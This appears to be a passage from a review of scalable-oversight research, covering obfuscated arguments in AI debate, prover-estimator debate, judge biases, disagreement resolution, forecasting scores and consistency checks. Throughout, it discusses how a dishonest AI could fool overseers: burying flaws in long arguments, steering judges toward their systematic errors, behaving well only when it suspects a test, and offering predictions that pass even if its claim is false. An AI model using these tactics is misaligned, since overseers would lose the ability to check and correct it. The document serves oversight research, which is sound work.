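An opponent who has found two patients with liver damage can show their records to the medicines panel. But an opponent may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest opponent can locate.

### How the problem came up

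Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they had people debate physics questions (*Debate update*, 2020). They chose judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong. At first, dishonest debaters could dodge questions, or make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. The researchers then made debaters list explicit claims, and let them question an opponent's teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. Even under these rules, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

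To defend a false answer, the debater picks a subclaim that would support it and has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. At least one of these two claims must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater defends each claim in the same way, and repeats this for every new claim. In a version that Barnes and Christiano work out in formal logic, exactly one claim is false at every level, so after ten levels there are 1,024 small claims and only one is false.

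Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it, and would have to check 950 for a 95% chance. If the judge initially thought the argument was as likely to be sound as flawed, finding no error in 20 steps raises their confidence that it is sound from 50% to 50.5%. If 100 steps were false, a judge who checked 20 would find at least one about 88% of the time.

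According to Barnes and Christiano, a judge can't tell such an argument from an honest one under these conditions:

- A few false steps are enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument is too long for a simple search to find them.
- Neither debater knows where they are, so the honest opponent can only say that each step has a small chance of being false.
- A debater with a sound argument can't convince the judge that an opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. Otherwise, the judge could treat the opponent's failure to find one as evidence that the argument is sound.

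One of their examples involves RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't reliably tell which. Anyone who could would be able to factor the number, which no known method can do in a practical amount of time.

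Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The dishonest physics arguments contained nothing comparable that an honest debater could point to. An AI opponent could have the same problem with the heart drug. It might recognise the drug as dangerous from its resemblance to thousands of other compounds without knowing which of 1,000 steps in a dosage model was wrong.

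### Why the panel can't just reject long arguments

A panel that rejected every long argument with no visible flaw would never accept an obfuscated one. But it would also reject every safe drug whose safety could be shown only by such an argument. In interactive-proof terms, the rule would be sound but far from complete, and its discrimination on these drugs would be zero.

Honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. Barnes and Christiano show two that already had 20 to 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 steps should be only 74% sure that all of them are right, if errors are independent.

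Experts are often justifiably confident of things they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step. They may rely on concepts the layperson lacks, or on a sense of what works that comes from experience. An honest debater may therefore have to give an argument that differs from the reasoning behind its own belief, so a judge can't identify the dishonest debater just by asking whose argument is unfaithful to their reasoning.

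A reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the argument looks suspicious. The reply was that the honest debater might be relying on a feeling, gained from solving many physics problems, that one approach is messier than another. Such a feeling would be hard to justify to a judge.

Barnes and Christiano describe examples from these debates but give no success rate, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They also acknowledge that mathematicians have believed faulty proofs for years, so the problem isn't unique to their debate rules.

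### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives its own probability for the answer.
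2. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

The prover gains points if the probability was wrong in the direction it named and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction. Larger errors count for more. The rules test each estimate against the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims, except in the last round, when they test it against the person's judgment.

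This helps with obfuscated arguments. As a simplified example, suppose again that one step in 1,000 is false and neither AI can identify it. The estimator can reject the conclusion and still give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. If the prover challenges that estimate as too low for a particular step, it gains 0.001 points in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 points in the other. On average it gains nothing, because it can't identify the false step.

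The theorem shows that a prover can secure a certain average score, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. It also shows that for every prover, there is an estimator with only moderately more computing power that limits the prover's average score to little more than its share of correct answers would earn. A prover therefore has to answer most questions correctly to get a high score.

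Stability limits how much small doubts about an argument's subclaims can add up to doubt about its conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the argument concludes that most of the studies find this. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to make that conclusion false, so ρ is 60/15 = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

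An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be true has a ρ of 1,000. Its conclusion can be certainly wrong even if each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, as in the obfuscated argument above. The protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an honest one of the same form, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect many mathematical proofs to be unstable in this way. They suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate for the rest.

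The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, so it may fail on a particular one. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds one. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary of the first version, Irving adds that the two AIs must have similar knowledge and abilities. If the prover is much stronger, it may know where a flaw is when the estimator doesn't. Barnes comments that the result shouldn't much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and Irving agrees. Her original question was how to recognise honest arguments that are long and fragile, and this protocol does not provide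 a way to do that.

How much is lost depends on how often a true claim has a stable argument. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, but someone has to show that the evidence is independent. If ten studies of the heart drug all used the same faulty instrument to measure its concentration in the blood, the panel has much less evidence than it seems to have.

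*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to each individual question. In its protocol, the opponent can win outright by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the prover claims that 50 of 99 studies support a drug, for example, a single mistake could reverse the majority. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim to challenge. If the prover claims that 60 of 90 studies support the drug when in fact no majority does, at least 15 of those 60 claims are false, so a random choice among them has at least a 25% chance of hitting a false one.

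If the argument has three levels like this, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the lie, and 191 debates have a 95% chance. Examining every branch would require checking 729,000 subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. Handling fragile arguments would therefore require knowing something about how people's answers to different questions relate to each other.

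### When the judge makes predictable mistakes

Even a short argument can mislead a judge who always gets some kind of step wrong. Suppose the medicines panel correctly judges 90% of the kinds of step in drug arguments but always misjudges the other 10%, perhaps those involving conditional probabilities. If each debate ended on a random kind of step, the panel would be wrong 10% of the time. But an AI trained to win could learn to steer almost every debate towards the kinds of step the panel misjudges.

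In *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*, Irving (2025) models a human judge as giving somewhat random answers. A debate can overcome random errors by asking the judge enough times, but asking again doesn't help if the judge is consistently wrong. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Charlie Steiner gives the example of people who always find negatively worded claims improbable. The prover could exploit this bias because it writes and selects the subclaims. Irving replies that a systematic bias could produce a wrong answer even if people examined every branch of the argument.

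The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study showed one such bias when they became more confident in the AI's wrong answers after researching them. Training can also turn a few errors by the judge into a large error in what a model learns, as *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves.

Voudouris and colleagues (2026) call exploiting such biases "judge hacking". According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

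Suppose a jury of three decides by majority, and each member misjudges 10% of the kinds of step an argument can contain. If all three misjudge the same kinds, the jury also misjudges 10%. If no two members misjudge the same kind, the jury misjudges none. If their weaknesses are unrelated, at least two members misjudge the same kind of step in 2.8% of cases, so the jury misjudges 2.8%. That is a large improvement against a debater who argues at random, but a debater trained against this jury would search for the 2.8%. The benefit then depends on whether the debater can find those kinds of step and build an argument that uses them.

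Finding judges with different weaknesses may be hard. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time and its best single member 89.55%, because the strongest models made mostly the same mistakes. Letting the judges discuss their answers may also undo the benefit of a jury. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, a minority gave up a right answer more often than it corrected a wrong one. In diverse panels, this pattern reversed.

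### Working together to find the disputed point

Another approach is to have the AIs resolve their disagreement themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models look for the crux, the premise or step that causes their disagreement. In each of up to five rounds, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then reads the discussion and chooses an answer. If two AIs disagreed about the heart drug because they made different assumptions about how fast the liver breaks it down, the panel could order a laboratory test of that rate.

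The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. The table compares the average accuracy of two weak judges with that of the stronger adviser.

| What the judge saw | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
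| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser's own accuracy | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, and the advantage was statistically significant in eight. But on average, a judge who always followed the stronger adviser would have done slightly better than either method.

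The judges also did little judging. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. So the method rarely left a smaller point for the judge to check, and when the advisers agreed on a wrong answer, the judge almost always accepted it. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better.

Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers generally follow instructions and reason honestly, and acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat both methods. Their approach also helps little with an obfuscated argument. If neither AI knows which of 1,000 steps is false, the honest one can't name the step that would settle the disagreement.

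### Testing whether these limits matter in practice

Barnes wants experiments to test whether well-trained judges who study each case in depth reach the right answer very reliably. Many experiments test only whether a method beats some alternative by a statistically significant margin. Irving thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, suggests a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. This would test whether people can find stable arguments for judgments that depend partly on taste.

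A direct test for obfuscated arguments would need arguments with flaws that researchers can locate but debaters can't easily find. Researchers could use long mathematical arguments, have a computer check each step, and hide the results from the debaters. After training the debaters to win, they would measure how often an honest debater who rejects a false conclusion can name a false step. If honest debaters usually can, obfuscation is not much of an obstacle for arguments of that kind. If they do little better than chance, the researchers would need to measure how often honest debaters can instead find a stable argument for a true answer. Old drugs with a settled safety record would suit this second test better than mathematics, because the evidence about them comes from many imperfect studies.

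Researchers could test for systematic errors by first recording which kinds of steps a jury misjudges, then training debaters against that jury. If debates increasingly ended on those steps and the jury's accuracy fell, the debaters would have learned to exploit its weaknesses. Researchers could then repeat the training with a more diverse jury to see whether diversity prevents this or only delays it.

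## Can overseers check predictions instead of reasons?

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Doctors trust it because patients did better on it in trials. An overseer could likewise decide whether to trust an AI system by testing its answers and ignoring its reasons. The medicines panel would set aside the AI's ninety pages and check how often its claims about other drugs had proved correct.

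Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, compare three tools for holding an AI system to account:

- Explanation shows which factors led to a decision. It suits problems that people can't fully specify in advance.
- Empirical evidence shows how a system performs overall, for example that an automatic landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots. It suits problems with clear outcomes, where people can afford to wait for some failures.
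- Theoretical guarantees prove that a system follows certain rules, such as an agreed way of counting votes. Machine-checked proofs belong here, but most real problems are too untidy for them.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that demanding explanations can make decisions worse. Engineers might reject an accurate system because nobody can reduce its reasoning to a few familiar factors, or an official might pass over the best option for one that is easier to defend. But statistics can't settle who was to blame for a particular decision. If the heart drug harmed someone, a court couldn't tell from a record of 95 correct verdicts in 100 whether the panel should have noticed this mistake.

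*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) considers how evaluators should treat claims they can't verify because the AI understands the subject better than they do. Penalising such claims would stop people from benefiting from the AI's understanding, but assuming they are correct would let the AI lie freely. Evaluators can avoid both problems by testing claims whose consequences people can observe. For example, AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, and scientists can check its predictions in the laboratory even if they could never have made them.

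### Predictions about the world

If an AI gives the heart drug a 90% chance of being safe, one outcome can't show whether 90% was the right figure. But the panel can score many such forecasts together. The usual measure is the Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025) defines as the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

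Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who thinks a drug has a 70% chance of being safe can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%, and lower scores are better. The score doesn't depend on the explanation, so an AI gains nothing by drafting twenty explanations and submitting the most persuasive.

A low score may still be of little use to the panel. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that when most events turn out the same way, a forecaster can score well by giving the same probability every time. Suppose two AIs assess 100 drugs, of which 80 are safe, and the panel approves every drug that is given more than a 50% chance of being safe.

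| | Chance of being safe, according to the AI | Brier score | Safe drugs approved | Dangerous drugs approved | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 80% for every drug | 0.160 | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 0 points |
| Second AI | 96% for 75 drugs (72 are safe) and 32% for 25 drugs (8 are safe) | 0.083 | 72 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 75 points |

Both AIs give accurate probabilities, in the sense that 80% of the drugs rated at 80% are safe, and so on. But only the second AI's forecasts help the panel tell safe drugs from dangerous ones, and the panel can use them without reading any reasons. If 98 of the 100 drugs had been safe, an AI that always said 98% would have scored about 0.02, better than either of these AIs, even though its discrimination would have been zero. Overseers therefore need to compare an AI's score with the score from always predicting the base rate.

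AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. It asks for the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have seen the answers in training, as Epoch AI notes. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes an earlier round in which the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

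The human side of this comparison is weak. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the original superforecasters and the latest models had answered no questions in common, so the institute adjusts scores for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares steadily improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a financial interest in the matter, but the institute also acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

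Some entrants may also be submitting live market prices instead of doing their own analysis, as Good Judgment suspects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 entrants scored worse on market questions than the price ForecastBench gave them, and that none reliably beat it. The panel has no market price for a new drug, so it would need to know how well an AI forecasts without one.

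Live contests avoid the frozen baseline. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question that summer. The margin had been about 20 points a year earlier, and the new one is small enough that it could easily be chance. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, but the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the cup covers only four months and that its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches.

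Despite these reservations, overseers learned something from the scores that nobody could have learned by reading the bots' reasons. Scoring predictions would also still work if AI systems became far more capable than people, because overseers could still compare the predictions with what happened.

But the panel's question is harder than most of these because it asks what will happen to patients if the panel approves the drug. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts it consulted thought AI systems had improved since then but were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

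### Predictions about the system

Overseers can also test an explanation by using it to predict the AI's other answers. Suppose a bank's AI refuses someone a loan and gives their low income as the deciding factor. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that the applicant can reasonably expect to get the loan if their income rises. The researchers call this property counterfactual faithfulness and expect it to hold only for similar cases. For example, an explanation of how an AI assessed a frail, elderly patient needn't apply to a young one.

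An explanation can be treated as a rule that takes a case and predicts the AI's answer. The explanation is faithful around that case if the rule and the AI still agree after small changes to the case. A tester can count how often they agree without knowing the right answer or seeing inside the system.

Researchers who study language models use a similar measure, counterfactual simulatability, which is how well someone who has read a model's explanation can predict its answers to changed questions. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly. If it correctly says they can't, its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers. The study found that explanations from GPT-4 and other models of the time were often poor guides to the models' other answers,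 and that more plausible explanations were no better. These findings may not hold for current models.

A hint test looks for one cause that the researchers planted, but here the tester can change anything in the case. The medicines panel could run such a test in four steps:

1. The AI judges the heart drug safe and explains that it can't reach a harmful concentration in the blood.
2. Panel members who have read this predict the AI's verdicts on altered files, such as one with triple the dose and one with a different manufacturer's name.
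3. People who have seen the verdict but not the explanation make the same predictions.
4. The AI judges the altered files.

If the first group predicts 85 of 100 verdicts correctly and the second predicts 75, the explanation has improved predictions by only 10 points.

A predictable AI can still be wrong. One that judged drugs only by the manufacturer's name, and admitted it, would be easy to predict but would approve some dangerous ones.

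*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes predicting directly where a system will fail, whether or not it can explain itself. In one example, six AI systems that drive cars have the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's success depends mainly on how winding the road is, so passengers could learn when not to use it. Another's failures follow no simple pattern. Despite the equal averages, the first system is much more useful to someone deciding whether to set off.

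To build such a predictor, people need enough cases where they know the AI was wrong. The AI's own confidence is easier to obtain, but it is an unreliable substitute. It helped Jain and colleagues decide which fact-checks to send to people, but it was a poor guide on the wider range of questions that Xu and colleagues tested.

### Looking for contradictions

Sometimes an overseer can prove that an AI is wrong without knowing the right answer. If the AI gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one figure must be wrong, because a team has to survive the group stage to win. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. They find questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then check whether the AI's answers have the same relationship.

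Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. People can rarely tell whether its evaluation of a position is right. But if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, even a novice can see that turning or mirroring the board shouldn't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In 200,000 such positions, turning or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move that lowered its own estimate of Black's chances from 68% to zero.

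Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced its contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Using an algorithm to search for failures uncovered up to nine times as many as random sampling did. This kind of targeted search may be necessary for testing very capable systems, because their mistakes are rare.

Fluri and colleagues also had two OpenAI models make forecasts. The table shows how often the models' answers contradicted each other by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

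| What should be true | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts move in only one direction over time where they must (a world record can't get worse) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Forecasts for two events obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

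When GPT-4 was told to answer each question together with its opposite, large contradictions fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the first check but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions. Training a model to pass the checks developers know about may therefore not make it more consistent in general, so overseers would benefit from keeping some checks secret.

For bail decisions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. People who disagree about who deserves bail can still agree that an extra crime shouldn't help a suspect get it.

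These language models are long out of date. A later study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which Paleka also worked on, measured contradictions between forecasts by how much money a gambler could make from them. If an AI gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a gambler could sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The gambler would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Overseers can therefore use consistency as an early, imperfect indication of accuracy.

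The medicines panel could rearrange the trials in the file and see whether the AI's verdict changed, or add another patient with liver damage and see whether the AI became more confident that the drug was safe. Either result would show that the AI had made a mistake, though not which answer was wrong. The panel would learn less if the AI passed, because an AI that relied on the manufacturer's name would give the same verdict however the trials were arranged, and would be wrong about every dangerous drug from a trusted company.

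### How many tests are enough?

If an AI fails in 1% of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests is 0.99ⁿ. This falls just below 5% at n = 299. So after about 300 cases without a failure, an overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. If the AI fails once during testing, the number needed for the 1% claim rises from 299 to 473.

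The medicines panel worries most about the AI declaring a dangerous drug safe, and it can test for that only with dangerous drugs. If a fifth of all drugs are dangerous, the panel needs about 1,500 drugs to get 300 dangerous ones. At 50 new drugs a year, that would take 30 years, and developers would have replaced the AI many times by then. Testing the AI on old drugs with settled records would be quicker, but its training data may have included their side effects.

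The calculation also holds only if future cases resemble past ones. Three hundred correct verdicts on blood pressure pills are little evidence of how well the AI will judge the first drug of a completely new type. Evans and colleagues describe a similar hope that an AI that learns in training to answer truthfully where people can check will also do so where they can't, but they consider this very unclear.

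A system that recognises tests would also undermine the calculation. In one test described earlier, OpenAI's models wrote that they might be under evaluation far more often than they did in real use. If an AI behaves well only when it suspects a test, 300 clean results don't show how it behaves the rest of the time. Overseers could instead check a random sample of its ordinary work without warning. But the AI might still recognise which answers nobody can check soon. For example, it could forecast next month's events accurately but slant its claims about a drug's effects in 20 years.

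### Outcomes that arrive late or never

If the heart drug causes cancer after ten years of use, many patients will have taken it before the mistake appears in the AI's record. The panel could then treat the AI's worsening Brier score as a reason to doubt its next recommendation.

The panel's decisions also keep it from seeing some outcomes. Fluri and colleagues note that when a suspect stays in jail, nobody can check a prediction that the suspect would reoffend if released. Likewise, if the panel refuses a drug, it may never learn whether the drug was safe. In the earlier example, the panel followed the second AI's advice and refused 25 drugs, eight of which were safe. The AI's visible record would contain 72 successes and three failures, but not the eight safe drugs that patients never received.

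A prediction can also change what happens. Suppose the AI warns that the heart drug will damage patients' livers, so doctors test their blood every month and stop treatment at the first sign of damage. Few patients are harmed, and the warning looks wrong. The panel could ask for a forecast that accounts for the monitoring, but the AI would then need to predict how people will react to the forecast. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency checks don't handle such predictions well either, because more than one forecast may come true if people believe it.

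Questions of value may have no outcome to check a prediction against. The panel can score a forecast of how many strokes the drug will cause, but not the AI's judgment that preventing 100 heart attacks justifies causing ten strokes. People could agree on every medical result and still disagree about that judgment. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend explanation for such problems, since people can't fully specify their aims in advance. Yet in the experiment by Lane and colleagues, a written rationale made people more likely to follow the AI on subjective criteria.

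### What explanations add to tests

Overseers might need ten years to test a verdict that the heart drug is safe if it comes without an explanation. An explanation can specify in advance which observations would count against the verdict, and overseers may be able to make some of those observations within weeks.

Suppose the panel thinks there is an 80% chance that the drug is safe. The AI explains that the liver clears each dose overnight, so almost none should remain in patients' blood the next morning. The members estimate that they would see this result 95% of the time if the drug is safe and 40% of the time if it is dangerous. Their confidence that the drug is safe should then rise to about 90% if blood tests confirm the prediction and fall to 25% if they don't. The test is useful even if the AI reached its verdict in some other way, because the blood levels are evidence about the drug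 itself.

But an AI that seeks approval has a reason to offer predictions that would come true even if its claim were false. It might predict that patients will feel well after the first dose, which could be just as likely with a dangerous drug as with a safe one. If so, confirming the prediction would leave the panel's estimate at 80%. As in an interactive proof, the value of a passed check depends on how often a false claim would pass it, and here the panel has to estimate that rate without fully understanding the drug. A second AI that is rewarded for exposing mistakes could help by proposing the observations most likely to prove the first one wrong. Both AIs would have to commit to their predictions before anyone took the blood samples.

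An explanation can also help the panel decide how far existing results apply. If the drug is safe only because the liver clears it overnight, even a large trial in people with healthy livers is weak evidence that it is safe for patients with cirrhosis. The panel could then approve the drug for the first group and require a separate trial for the second.
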